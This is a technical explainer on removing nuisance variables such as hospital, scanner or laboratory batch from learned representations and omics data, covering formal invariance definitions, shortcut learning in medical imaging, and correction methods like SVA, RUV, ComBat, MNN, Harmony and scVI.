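# Removing nuisance variables from learned representations and checking that they are really gone

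## What does it mean for a nuisance variable to be gone?

A nuisance variable is a factor that affects data but should not affect the answer someone wants from them. In genomics the usual example is the batch, because samples that one laboratory processed together resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the organisms they came from. In medical imaging it is the scanner or the hospital. The resulting systematic differences between groups are called batch effects, or site effects when the groups are places. The internal features that a neural network computes from a scan also carry traces of where the scan came from. Researchers try to remove these traces and then check that they are gone, but "gone" has at least five meanings that are easy to confuse.

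A study of pneumonia detection shows why one might want to remove a nuisance variable. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from each. A network could therefore appear good at detecting pneumonia by recognising the hospital.

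The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can measure how well a patient's hospital predicts pneumonia without the image. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new scans from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Much of the pooled score therefore came from comparing patients across hospitals. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the same network scored 0.815.

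Let X be the input (here the scan), Y the task label (pneumonia or not) and S the nuisance variable (the hospital). A network turns X into a representation Z, a list of numbers that its later steps use. To test whether Z contains information about S, researchers usually freeze the network and train a separate predictor, called a probe, to recover S from Z. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in Z.

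Probes can predict site from almost every representation tested. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed three frozen brain-MRI models and predicted a scan's site with a score of about 0.9, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of the three was an untrained copy with random weights, and it did as well as the trained ones. The raw image, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex. The site signal was therefore already in the scans. However, "site" in such data covers the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited, and only some of this is a nuisance.

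### Five claims

Someone who reports that S is gone may mean any of the following.

- Equal group means: the average of Z is the same at every site, E[Z | S = s] = E[Z].
- Linear guardedness: no linear predictor of S from Z does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. (A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. Squared error and log loss are both convex.)
- Marginal independence, Z ⊥ S: Z alone gives no information about S to any predictor, linear or otherwise.
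- Conditional independence, Z ⊥ S | Y: Z gives no information about S among cases that share the same label. A violation is conditional leakage.
- Counterfactual invariance: f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all sites s and s′, where f is the model's prediction and X(s) is the scan that the same patient would have had at site s.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal means and linear guardedness are equivalent when S is categorical, each of its groups has positive probability, and Z has a finite mean. Under a convex loss, a predictor's average loss within a site is at least the loss of its average prediction there, and a linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the site's average features. If those average features are the same at every site, some constant guess therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor. If they differ, some linear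 predictor beats every constant guess under log loss. Both properties are also equivalent to every component of Z having zero covariance with S.

Linear guardedness guarantees that no linear probe beats a constant prediction on a convex loss, but the guarantee does not extend to accuracy or AUROC, which are not convex losses. Suppose a feature is always 0 at hospital A, while at hospital B it is −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so the feature is linearly guarded, and a logistic probe fitted to optimality would return a constant. Yet a threshold at −0.5 identifies the hospital correctly for 95% of scans if the hospitals are equally common. An earlier paper, *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), explicitly defines guardedness with respect to a chosen family of predictors.

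Marginal independence has no such restriction, and it implies equal means whenever the means exist. Equal means don't imply marginal independence, as the two-hospital feature shows, except in special cases such as a single yes-or-no feature, whose mean determines its whole distribution.

### When the label unlocks the site

Marginal independence means that Z alone carries no information about S, but this is not enough to establish that S is gone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-bit counterexample. Let Y and S be independent fair coin flips, and let Z be 1 exactly when they differ (their "exclusive or"). The four rows below are equally likely.

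| Y | S | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When Z = 1, the case is in one of the two middle rows, where S is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A probe of Z alone therefore predicts S no better than chance. Someone who also knows that Y = 0 can determine S with certainty. Z and S are therefore marginally independent but completely dependent once Y is known.

Even a probe that receives both Z and Y can miss this dependence. The averages of Z and Y are the same for both values of S, so a single linear probe on the pair predicts S no better than a constant. A probe fitted separately within each label succeeds. If Z determined Y exactly, knowing Y would add nothing to Z, so marginal independence would imply conditional independence. But real features rarely determine the label, so in practice Z can be independent of S overall and still depend on S within each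 label.

He and colleagues used the linear eraser from *LEACE* to remove the presence of a chest tube (S) from representations of chest radiographs, where Y was a collapsed lung. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe for the tube scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level. On new patients, a probe that also received the diagnosis still detected the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

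Independence from S given Y does not imply overall independence from S either, unless Y and S are independent. A perfect pneumonia score is 1 for every patient with the disease and 0 for everyone else. Given the diagnosis, it carries no information about the hospital. But its average is 0.342 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, because a larger share of Mount Sinai's patients have pneumonia.

More generally, suppose that Y is binary and that Z ⊥ S | Y. Then Z has one distribution among the sick and one among the healthy, and the two hospitals only mix them in different proportions. The difference between the hospitals equals

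(P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)) × (distribution of Z among the sick − distribution of Z among the healthy).

This product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. So when Y and S are associated, a representation that is informative about a binary label cannot satisfy both marginal and conditional independence. He and colleagues prove this and a linear version, in which the group means cannot match both overall and within each diagnosis if the sick and the healthy differ in mean. With three or more labels, exceptions occur only when the proportions take particular values.

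### The patient at the other hospital

Counterfactual invariance is the claim closest to what people usually have in mind. It concerns individual cases, where the other four concern distributions. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced it to formalise a familiar kind of test, in which one changes an irrelevant part of the input and looks for a change in the prediction. They also proved which independence it implies, and the answer depends on what causes what:

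- If the label causes the input, the prediction is independent of S given Y.
- If the input causes the label, and S and Y share a hidden cause but the sampling did not select on them, the prediction is marginally independent of S.
- If the input causes the label and the association comes from selection alone, the prediction is again independent of S given Y, provided that the part of X untouched by S would suffice to predict Y once S is fixed.

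Pneumonia causes shadows on a radiograph, which suggests that conditional independence is the right target. But Zech and colleagues took their labels from reports that radiologists wrote after looking at the images. If Y means the report, the causal arrow runs from X to Y, and marginal independence may be the right target. The choice between these targets depends on what Y means and can't be made from the data alone.

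*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a setting in which the input causes the label and enforcing conditional independence discards the signal that predicts the label. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), which deals with medical images, argues that every method for reducing bias and every metric for measuring it must assume some causal structure. That seems right, so a report of "invariance" is incomplete without its causal assumptions.

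Independence does not imply counterfactual invariance, as Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. Their counterexample is again an exclusive or, this time between the site S and a trait U of each scan, where U is a fair coin flip unrelated to hospital or disease. The prediction is 1 when S and U differ. Half the scans at each hospital then get a 1, overall and within each diagnosis, so the prediction is independent of S both marginally and conditionally on diagnosis. But moving any patient to the other hospital would flip that patient's prediction. For yes-or-no predictions, Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences bounds how often the prediction would stay the same after such a move.

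Another result, for discrete variables, is more discouraging. In almost all causal models, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use only parts of the input that S does not affect. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as a site that adds exactly 2 to a whole-number measurement when the prediction depends only on whether the number is odd. A scanner plausibly affects every pixel of a scan. If the result carries over to scans, only constant predictions are exactly invariant, and a useful model can be at best approximately invariant. Even approximate invariance is hard to check, because nobody observes the scan a patient would have had at another hospital. The closest substitute is to scan the same person at both hospitals.

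### Information that the model does not use

A probe that recovers S from Z shows that Z contains information about S, but not that the model's answer depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that later steps never access.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how well patient attributes could be recovered from a model's features and how much classifiers trained on the same features relied on them. A linear probe recovered patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but subtracting the linear trace of sex and retraining the classifiers lowered their average AUROC for chest findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifiers'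 average by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes tested. These drops measure only the classifiers' linear use of each attribute.

A variable can affect a model's output even when probes recover little of it. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping certain middle-layer features changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. The strength of a site signal also does not reliably predict how much performance will fall on other datasets. Across 11 models of blood-cell images, *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found essentially no correlation (−0.09) between that drop and how well a probe could identify the scanner.

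A model can use a variable even when its outputs carry no information about that variable. Belrose and colleagues argue that the outputs must carry information about any variable the model uses. This is a sensible working assumption, but it fails for Fawkes and Evans's coin-flip prediction, which carries no information about the hospital yet depends on it in every case. The example is contrived, and such exact cancellation should be rare, but it shows that inferring "unused" from "absent" requires a causal assumption that a probe cannot supply.

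### Why confounding makes removal both desirable and difficult

Confounding means that S and the outcome of interest are associated, so their effects are hard to separate. This is why site information is dangerous. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, a study of brain scans from 41 sites, describes the risk that a disease classifier may turn out to be a "secret site classifier".

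Zech and colleagues tested this with cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied the rate at each hospital. When the two rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from the two training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, scores at the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The hospitals were presumably just as easy to recognise in the balanced cohort, but recognising them did not help the network predict pneumonia.

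The association between hospital and diagnosis also complicates removal. Average Z differs between two hospitals partly because patients with the same diagnosis have different Z at each, and partly because one hospital has a higher proportion of sick patients. The second part of the difference lies along the direction that separates sick from healthy patients, so removing the whole difference also removes some of the disease signal, which is overcorrection. If only the within-diagnosis part is removed, Z still predicts the hospital because it carries information about the disease.

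Telling the parts apart requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case occurs at every site, so that similar cases can be compared. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates poor overlap with two batches that record disease against age, one mostly of younger people and the other mostly of older people. A standard correction fits a straight line for age, extends it into ages that a batch barely covers, and attributes what remains to the batch. In the paper's simulation, the batch with higher values before correction had lower values afterwards. Comparing only people in the shared age range avoided the error but left a smaller sample. Restricting the comparison in this way does not correct for differences that nobody recorded.

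The pneumonia data do overlap somewhat, since 1,353 of the NIH's 112,120 radiographs show pneumonia. If every pneumonia patient had been at Mount Sinai and every healthy one at the NIH, Y and S would have been the same variable, and no analysis of those scans could have distinguished traces of the disease from traces of the hospital. Bridgeford and colleagues argue that a method should return "no answer" for data like that.

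## How do genomics methods find and remove batch effects?

A gene-expression study measures how active thousands of genes are in each sample, so X is a table with a row for each sample and a column for each gene. Y might be whether a sample came from a tumour, and S is the batch. Values shift from batch to batch even when a laboratory is careful. Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016) report in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* that batch accounted for up to 40% of the variance in their data, even though the operator, reagents, temperature and humidity stayed the same.

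Laboratories routinely normalise their data so that the overall distribution of values matches across samples, but this does not remove batch effects. Oytam and colleagues point out that giving every gene the value of the gene before it would not change the distribution.

Good design helps more, because spreading the treatments evenly over the batches avoids confounding treatment with batch. If each treatment had its own batch, the two would be completely confounded. Even in a balanced study, differences between batches add to the variation within each treatment group and can hide weak effects, so correction still helps.

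### Finding a batch effect

The usual first check is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of gene measurements that vary most across samples. An analyst plots the samples on the first two components and colours them by processing date. If samples from the same day cluster together, something that differed between days affected many genes at once. Regressing each component on date gives the share of its variance associated with date.

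Such plots show only the largest sources of variation, so they can miss a moderate batch effect in a component that isn't plotted. *variancePartition* instead fits a regression to each gene to estimate how much of its variance each recorded factor explains, such as donor, date or disease. It also identifies genes that depart from the general trend.

Oytam and colleagues tested for batch effects with guided principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the batch averages differ most, then tests whether the data vary more in that direction than they would if the batch labels were shuffled. In their three datasets the p-values were 0.008, 0.037 and 0.225, so the evidence for a batch effect ranged from strong to negligible. They treat the p-value as a rough measure of the effect's size, which is risky. In *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch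 effects in genomic studies*, Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) warn that even trivial differences become significant in a large enough dataset. They use a modified test that allows for this, and they compare the spread and shape of the batches as well as their averages.

None of these checks can show that the batch caused the difference. If a laboratory ran most of its tumours on Monday, Monday will predict gene expression even if the equipment worked identically all week. Negative controls and technical replicates can help. The biology under study should not affect a negative control gene, so if the gene's level follows the batch, the cause is probably something else. A technical replicate is a repeated measurement of the same sample. *Revisiting batch effect correction* reports that identical blood samples can give substantially different data in separate batches, and biology can't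 explain those differences.

Replicates also allow a simple correction. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* includes three replicates of one reference sample in every batch. For each gene, the analyst subtracts the replicates' average from every other sample in the batch, on a logarithmic scale. Because every batch contains the same reference, this could work even if all the tumours were in one batch and all the healthy samples in another. But it assumes that a batch shifts the reference and the study samples by the same amount.

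### When nobody recorded the batch

Often the records contain only a date, or no information about batches at all. Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, start from the observation that a hidden factor affecting hundreds of genes leaves a common pattern in all of them. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) estimates this pattern without identifying its cause. For gene g in sample j, the model is

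x_gj = μ_g + f_g(y_j) + Σₖ λ_kg h_kj + e_gj

Here μ_g is the gene's baseline, f_g(y_j) is the effect of the label, and e_gj is noise. Each h_k is a hidden pattern across samples, and λ_kg is the strength of its effect on gene g. The method has six steps:

1. Fit each gene using Y alone, and keep the residuals (what the fit leaves unexplained).
2. Decompose the residuals into patterns across samples, with the same calculation that underlies principal component analysis.
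3. Shuffle each gene's residuals separately, which destroys any pattern that genes share, and repeat the decomposition many times. Keep the real patterns that explain more variance than the shuffled ones.
4. For each remaining pattern, find the genes associated with it.
5. Return to the original values of those genes, decompose them, and take the pattern that correlates best with the residual one. This is a surrogate variable.
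6. Include the surrogate variables when regressing each gene on Y, as one would include age or sex.

Step 5 goes back to the original values because the residual patterns from step 3 are uncorrelated with Y by construction, whereas a real batch may well be correlated with Y. Using the original values allows for that correlation.

Leek and Storey simulated 1,000 studies in which disease and one hidden factor affected overlapping sets of genes. The surrogate variable's average correlation with the hidden factor was 0.95, and it was still 0.94 when the hidden factor had an average correlation of 0.50 with disease. These conditions were favourable because the hidden factor acted additively, as in the model.

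They also tested SVA on kidney samples from 133 patients, looking for genes whose activity changes with age. The samples came from two kinds of kidney tissue, and the researchers withheld the tissue type from the method. The main surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with tissue type. Including this variable raised the number of age-related genes found from 422 to more than 500, while including the recorded tissue type gave 795. SVA therefore recovered a useful part of the missing information, but far from all of it.

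But tissue type is biology, not a laboratory artefact. SVA treats any strong pattern shared by many genes as unwanted unless the analyst has included its cause in the model. In a yeast study, it removed most of the distant effects of a few genetic loci that each influence hundreds of genes or more. This helped Leek and Storey find more genes affected by nearby variants (1,894 instead of 1,604), but it would have ruined a study of those loci. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* lists the removal of unknown but important biology as one of SVA's disadvantages. Another is that analysts must recompute the surrogate variables for every new dataset.

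Removal of unwanted variation (RUV) reduces this risk by using controls to locate the nuisance. In the notation used here, the model given in *Correcting gene expression data* is

X = Yβ + Wα + ε

where W holds the amount of each unwanted factor in each sample, α holds the effect of each factor on each gene, and ε is noise. Both W and α are unknown. For a negative control gene, β is zero by assumption, so any pattern that the control genes share should come from W. The version called RUV-2 decomposes the control genes' values, takes the k strongest patterns as its estimate of W, and then regresses every gene on Y and W together.

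RUV's result depends on the choice of control genes. *Multiple sclerosis risk variants regulate gene expression* used 575 housekeeping genes, which perform basic functions in all cells and should have fairly steady expression. *Transcriptome analysis of human brain tissue*, a study of Rett syndrome, discarded the 5,000 genes that differed most between patients and healthy people and used the rest as controls. Genes with small but real differences could survive that filter, and RUV might then treat part of the disease signal as unwanted. All twelve samples in the Rett study were on a single chip, and the researchers chose k = 2 as the smallest value that removed the effect of cell composition, so the variation treated as unwanted included some biology, as with SVA.

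*Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* accepts a set of control genes if using it improves various measures of correction quality, so the choice is only as reliable as those measures. The paper chooses the number of unwanted factors by trying a range of values, and reports that overestimating this number is usually, but not always, harmless.

With technical replicates, the analyst can rely less on control genes. *A new normalization for Nanostring nCounter gene expression data* describes a version called RUV-III. The method first subtracts from each replicate the average of all replicates of the same sample. This cancels the biology and leaves unwanted variation and noise, which the method uses to estimate α, the effect of each unwanted factor on each gene. It then uses the control genes to estimate W, the amount of each unwanted factor in every sample,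 and subtracts the product Wα from the data.

Comparing replicates reveals only variation that occurs between them. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* makes this point about RUVs, a related version that fails when batch and biology coincide perfectly. If all the replicates of each condition are in a single batch, comparing them doesn't show how the batches differ.

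### ComBat, for batches that are known

When the batches are known, researchers can estimate each batch's effect on each gene and reverse it. But a batch may contain too few samples for a reliable estimate. According to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch. ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic introduced in 2007, handles small batches by pooling information across genes. In *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data*, Chen, Grennan and colleagues (2011) compared ComBat with five other programs and found that it did best by most metrics.

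For gene g in sample j of batch s, ComBat assumes that

x_sjg = α_g + c_sj β_g + γ_sg + δ_sg ε_sjg

Here α_g is the gene's overall level, c_sj is a list of covariates such as diagnosis and age, and β_g contains their effects. The additive batch term γ_sg shifts the gene's average, and the multiplicative term δ_sg scales the noise ε_sjg, whose standard deviation is σ_g.

ComBat first estimates α, β and σ and standardises each value:

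u_sjg = (x_sjg − α̂_g − c_sj β̂_g) / σ̂_g

Within each batch, the mean of u is a first estimate of the additive effect, γ̂, and its standard deviation is a first estimate of the multiplicative effect, δ̂. ComBat adjusts these estimates using the other genes, giving γ\* and δ\*, and then computes the corrected value:

x\*_sjg = (σ̂_g / δ\*_sg)(u_sjg − γ\*_sg) + α̂_g + c_sj β̂_g

This example uses one gene, with no covariates and no adjustment from other genes, so γ\* = γ̂ and δ\* = δ̂. Batch 1 has mean 6 and standard deviation 2, and batch 2 has mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The batches are the same size, so the target mean is the average of their means, 8, and the target standard deviation is the square root of their average variance, √((4 + 1)/2) ≈ 1.58.

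| | Value of 8 in batch 1 | Value of 11 in batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised value, u | 0 | 1.90 |
| Additive effect, γ̂ | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| Multiplicative effect, δ̂ | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| (u − γ̂) / δ̂ | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected value | 9.58 | 9.58 |

Both values were one standard deviation above their own batch's mean, so both end up one standard deviation above the target mean, at 8 + 1.58 = 9.58. A value of 8 in batch 2 would be two standard deviations below its batch's mean and would become 4.84.

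The target mean and standard deviation depend on the share of samples in each batch, because the source code in *Adjust for batch effects using an empirical Bayes framework* weights each batch by its size. If batch 1 had contained three quarters of the samples, the target mean would have been 7 and the target standard deviation 1.80.

The example treats the whole gap between the batches as technical. Suppose instead that disease raises the gene's level by 4, and that a quarter of the patients in batch 1 have the disease, against three quarters in batch 2. Disease then accounts for 2 of the 4 units between the batch means, but ComBat without covariates would remove all 4. If diagnosis is included as a covariate, ComBat estimates its effect by comparing sick and healthy people within each batch, and removes only the other 2 units. ComBat takes out the biological effects before it rescales the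 data and adds them back afterwards, so that the batch terms do not absorb them (Brainder, 2026). Protecting a label this way can create false findings when the groups are unevenly spread across batches. If diagnosis and batch coincided completely, the code would stop with an error.

**Shrinkage.** ComBat assumes that the additive effects of one batch on different genes follow a normal distribution, with mean γ̄ and variance τ². It assumes that the squared multiplicative effects follow an inverse gamma distribution, a standard choice for variances, with parameters λ and θ. It estimates these four numbers from all the genes and then combines them with each gene's own data. *Category-ComBat with distribution coefficient* gives the resulting formulas, which for a batch of n samples are

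γ\* = (nτ²γ̂ + δ\*²γ̄) / (nτ² + δ\*²)

δ\*² = (θ + ½ Σⱼ(uⱼ − γ\*)²) / (n/2 + λ − 1)

Each formula depends on the other's result, so the program alternates between them until the values converge. This procedure is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior distributions from the data.

The first formula is a weighted average of the gene's own estimate and the average for all genes. Suppose γ̂ = 1.2 for one gene, while γ̄ = 0.3, τ² = 0.1 and δ\*² = 1. With 5 samples in the batch, γ\* is 0.6, which is closer to the average for all genes than to the gene's own estimate. With 50 samples it is 1.05, because the gene's own data carry more weight. *AutoComBat* notes that this averaging assumes a batch affects different features in similar ways. If a faulty reagent distorted only a few genes, ComBat would tend to undercorrect them.

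**Reference batches.** Adding a new batch changes the target that all batches are adjusted to match, so it also changes the corrected values of samples already in the study. This is a problem for medical tests with fixed thresholds. *Removing batch effects from purified plasma cell gene expression microarrays* (Stein, Qu and colleagues, 2015) examined an 80-gene risk score for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The score classified 7.5% of patients as high-risk in the batch used to develop it, and more than 43% in each of three other batches. After ComBat, it classified at least 21% as high-risk in every batch, including the original. Stein and colleagues then modified ComBat to leave the original batch unchanged and adjust the others to match it, and the high-risk share was between 7.3% and 7.7% in all four batches.

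That agreement is not fully reassuring. Stein and colleagues used no covariates, so the correction could have hidden a real difference in risk between the groups of patients. The risk scores did generally predict survival better after the correction, which is some evidence that it helped.

In one microarray dataset, 53,827 of 54,675 measurements differed significantly between batches before correction with ComBat, and none did afterwards. ComBat almost guarantees this result. Without covariates or shrinkage, it gives each gene the same mean in every batch, so by the equivalence that Belrose and colleagues proved, the corrected data are linearly guarded on the samples used for fitting. But ComBat adjusts each gene separately. If two genes are correlated in one batch but not in another, that difference remains after correction, and a nonlinear probe could use it to identify the batch.

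### Why single cells need other methods

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells. Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, point out that the proportions of cell types can differ between batches. ComBat can then distort the data even when there is no batch effect. Suppose a gene has level 5 in T cells and 0 in B cells. If T cells make up 80% of batch 1 and 20% of an equally large batch 2, the batch means are 4 and 1. Moving both to the common mean of 2.5 lowers the T cells in batch 1 to 3.5 and raises those in batch 2 to 6.5, so T cells that were identical before the correction now differ by 3.

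Including cell type as a covariate would solve this, but analysts usually identify cell types by clustering the data, and batch effects disturb the clusters. A laboratory also cannot sequence the same cell twice to obtain a technical replicate. Shydlouskaya, Haeryfar and Andrews (2026), in *Characterizing and mitigating protocol-dependent gene expression bias*, used matched samples from 36 people to compare two protocols that read RNA molecules from opposite ends (3′ and 5′). The matched samples still contained different cells, so they compared averages for each cell type.

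Single-cell methods therefore have to infer which cells in different batches correspond, and they do so at different stages of the analysis. The raw data are a matrix of counts, with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Software usually reduces each row to an embedding, a short list of numbers such as the cell's principal components. This embedding is a representation Z. The software then links each cell to the cells with the most similar embeddings, forming a neighbour graph, and computes clusters from that graph.

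**Mutual nearest neighbours (MNN)** changes the normalised count matrix. It pairs a cell from one batch with a cell from another if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. The difference between paired cells is an estimate of the batch effect. The method corrects each cell by a weighted average of the differences for nearby pairs, so the correction can vary between cell types.

In a one-gene example, batch 1 has a T cell at 0 and a B cell at 10, while batch 2 has only a T cell at 2. The B cell's nearest neighbour in batch 2 is the T cell at 2, but that T cell's nearest neighbour in batch 1 is the T cell at 0. Only the two T cells form a mutual pair, so the estimated batch effect is correctly 2. If batch 1 had contained only the B cell, the B cell would have paired with batch 2's T cell, and the correction would have erased the difference between them. MNN therefore assumes that the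 batches share at least one cell type and that batch effects are smaller than the differences between types. Shydlouskaya and colleagues found that fastMNN, a faster version, aligned the protocols well when their cell types matched but could distort individual genes when the types only partly overlapped.

**Harmony** changes the embedding and leaves the counts alone. It groups similar cells into clusters, allowing each cell to belong partly to several, and penalises clusters in which one batch is overrepresented. Within each cluster it estimates how far each batch lies from the shared centre. It then moves each cell:

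Z_corrected = Z − Σₖ rₖ b_k,S

where rₖ is the cell's degree of membership in cluster k and b_k,S is the offset of its batch there. Harmony repeats the clustering and correction until the result is stable. The assumption is that similar cells occur across batches, so that a cluster dominated by one batch is a sign of a technical difference. A cell type found in only one batch violates this, and Harmony may pull it towards a different type. And since the counts still contain the batch effect, anyone comparing gene levels afterwards has to account for it separately, for example by including batch as a covariate.

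**scVI** learns a new embedding with a neural network called a variational autoencoder. An encoder turns a cell's counts into a probability distribution q over Z, and a decoder tries to predict the counts from Z and the batch label S. Training maximises

E_q[log p(X | Z, S)] − KL(q(Z | X, S) ‖ p(Z))

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the counts. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for departing from a fixed distribution p(Z) that is the same for every batch. Since the decoder receives S directly, storing the batch in Z would increase the penalty without improving the predictions. This discourages batch information in Z but does not guarantee that none remains.

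scVI can also produce a corrected count matrix, by decoding every cell with the same batch label. Shydlouskaya and colleagues used it to estimate what cells from the 3′ protocol would have looked like under the 5′ protocol. This is an estimate of the counterfactual X(s′), and it depends on the assumption that a given Z represents the same biological state in both batches. If the batches contain different cell types, the shared p(Z) can also encourage the network to make those types look more alike than they are.

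**BBKNN** (batch-balanced k-nearest neighbours) changes only the neighbour graph. For each cell, it finds the nearest neighbours within every batch separately and combines the lists, so every cell has links to all batches. This works if each cell type occurs in every batch. If a type is missing from one batch, its cells get links to cells of another type in that batch.

Sometimes excluding the affected genes works better than correcting their values. Shydlouskaya and colleagues traced much of the difference between the two protocols to 867 genes. Excluding those genes reduced false findings more than any of the correction methods they tested, but it also lost whatever those genes would have revealed.

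## How are site effects removed from brain imaging data, and what remains afterwards?

In brain imaging, the nuisance variable is the scanner instead of the batch. Before analysis, software usually strips the skull from each scan, evens out its brightness and aligns the brain to a common template. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, tested whether such preprocessing hides where a scan came from. They took MRI scans of 592 people, half from the Cambridge Centre for Ageing and Neuroscience study (Cam-CAN) and half from UK Biobank, and matched the two groups for age and sex. Both studies used Siemens scanners of the same field strength with similar settings, so this was close to a best case for hiding the source.

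A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still identified the study a scan came from with 97.0% accuracy after rigid alignment, which only shifts and rotates the brain. Guessing would give 50%. Affine alignment, which also stretches brains to a common size, raised the accuracy to 98.8%. Converting the scans into grey matter maps left it between 80.2% and 96.6%, depending on the software and the alignment. Closer alignment made the study easier to identify, possibly because of interpolation.

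Glocker and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict sex. The table gives their accuracy.

| Data | Rigid alignment | Affine alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, balanced for sex | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Women from Cam-CAN, men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

When sex and study coincided, the classifier could score well by recognising the study, much as Zech and colleagues' network could recognise the hospital. The last row shows how much accuracy fell on a different scanner. With affinely aligned scans, a classifier trained and tested within Cam-CAN was right 77.7% of the time, but one trained on UK Biobank was right only 62.2% of the time on Cam-CAN. The drop was smaller with rigid alignment, probably because the classifier could still use brain size, which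 differs little between scanners, as a clue to sex.

Some of the difference between the studies may come from their participants. Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025), in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, distinguish measurement bias, which comes from the equipment and its settings, from sampling bias, which comes from whom each site recruits. Matching for age and sex removes only part of the sampling bias. In Rahbar's data, the site score in the networks' deeper layers kept at least 95% of its value after adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis, so those attributes explain little of it, though unrecorded ones could still contribute.

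### ComBat on brain measures

Glocker and colleagues tested preprocessing, which does not explicitly correct for site. The usual next step is ComBat, which Fortin and colleagues introduced to medical imaging in 2017. It uses the same formula as for genes, with sites as the batches. The columns of the table hold brain measures, such as cortical thickness in each region. In diffusion MRI they often hold fractional anisotropy, which describes how strongly water in the tissue moves in one preferred direction.

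Age matters more in brain imaging than it did in gene data, because brain structure changes throughout life and sites often recruit different age groups. ComBat therefore needs a good estimate of the effect of age, and it assumes that this effect is the same at every site. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025) argue in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* that this assumption is often wrong. If a scanner multiplies every value by some factor, it also multiplies the effect of age, but ComBat's multiplicative term rescales only the noise.

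Suppose the cortex thins by 0.010 mm a year at both site A and site B, but site B's scanner reads every thickness 20% too high, so the thinning there appears to be 0.012 mm a year. If the sites have equal numbers of people of the same ages, ComBat fits a common slope of 0.011 mm a year and then equalises the sites' averages and spread. The corrected measurements agree at the average age, but they still differ by about 0.05 mm for people 25 years older or younger, with site B's values lower for the older people and higher for the younger ones.

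Shrinkage can also leave unusual brain locations undercorrected, just as it can with unusual genes. Jodoin and colleagues point out that the prior can dominate a site's estimated variance even with more than 100 people. Under their formulas, this happens when the multiplicative effect varies little between locations.

**Outliers** can make ComBat introduce differences between sites. For example, two sites might each have twenty animals that all read 0, except for one at the second site that reads 10. The second site's average is then 0.5, and the average of both sites is 0.25. If ComBat only shifted each site's average to the overall average, the animals at the first site would move to 0.25, even though that site has no outlier, and the ordinary animals at the second would move to −0.25. Animals that were identical before the correction would now differ by 0.5.

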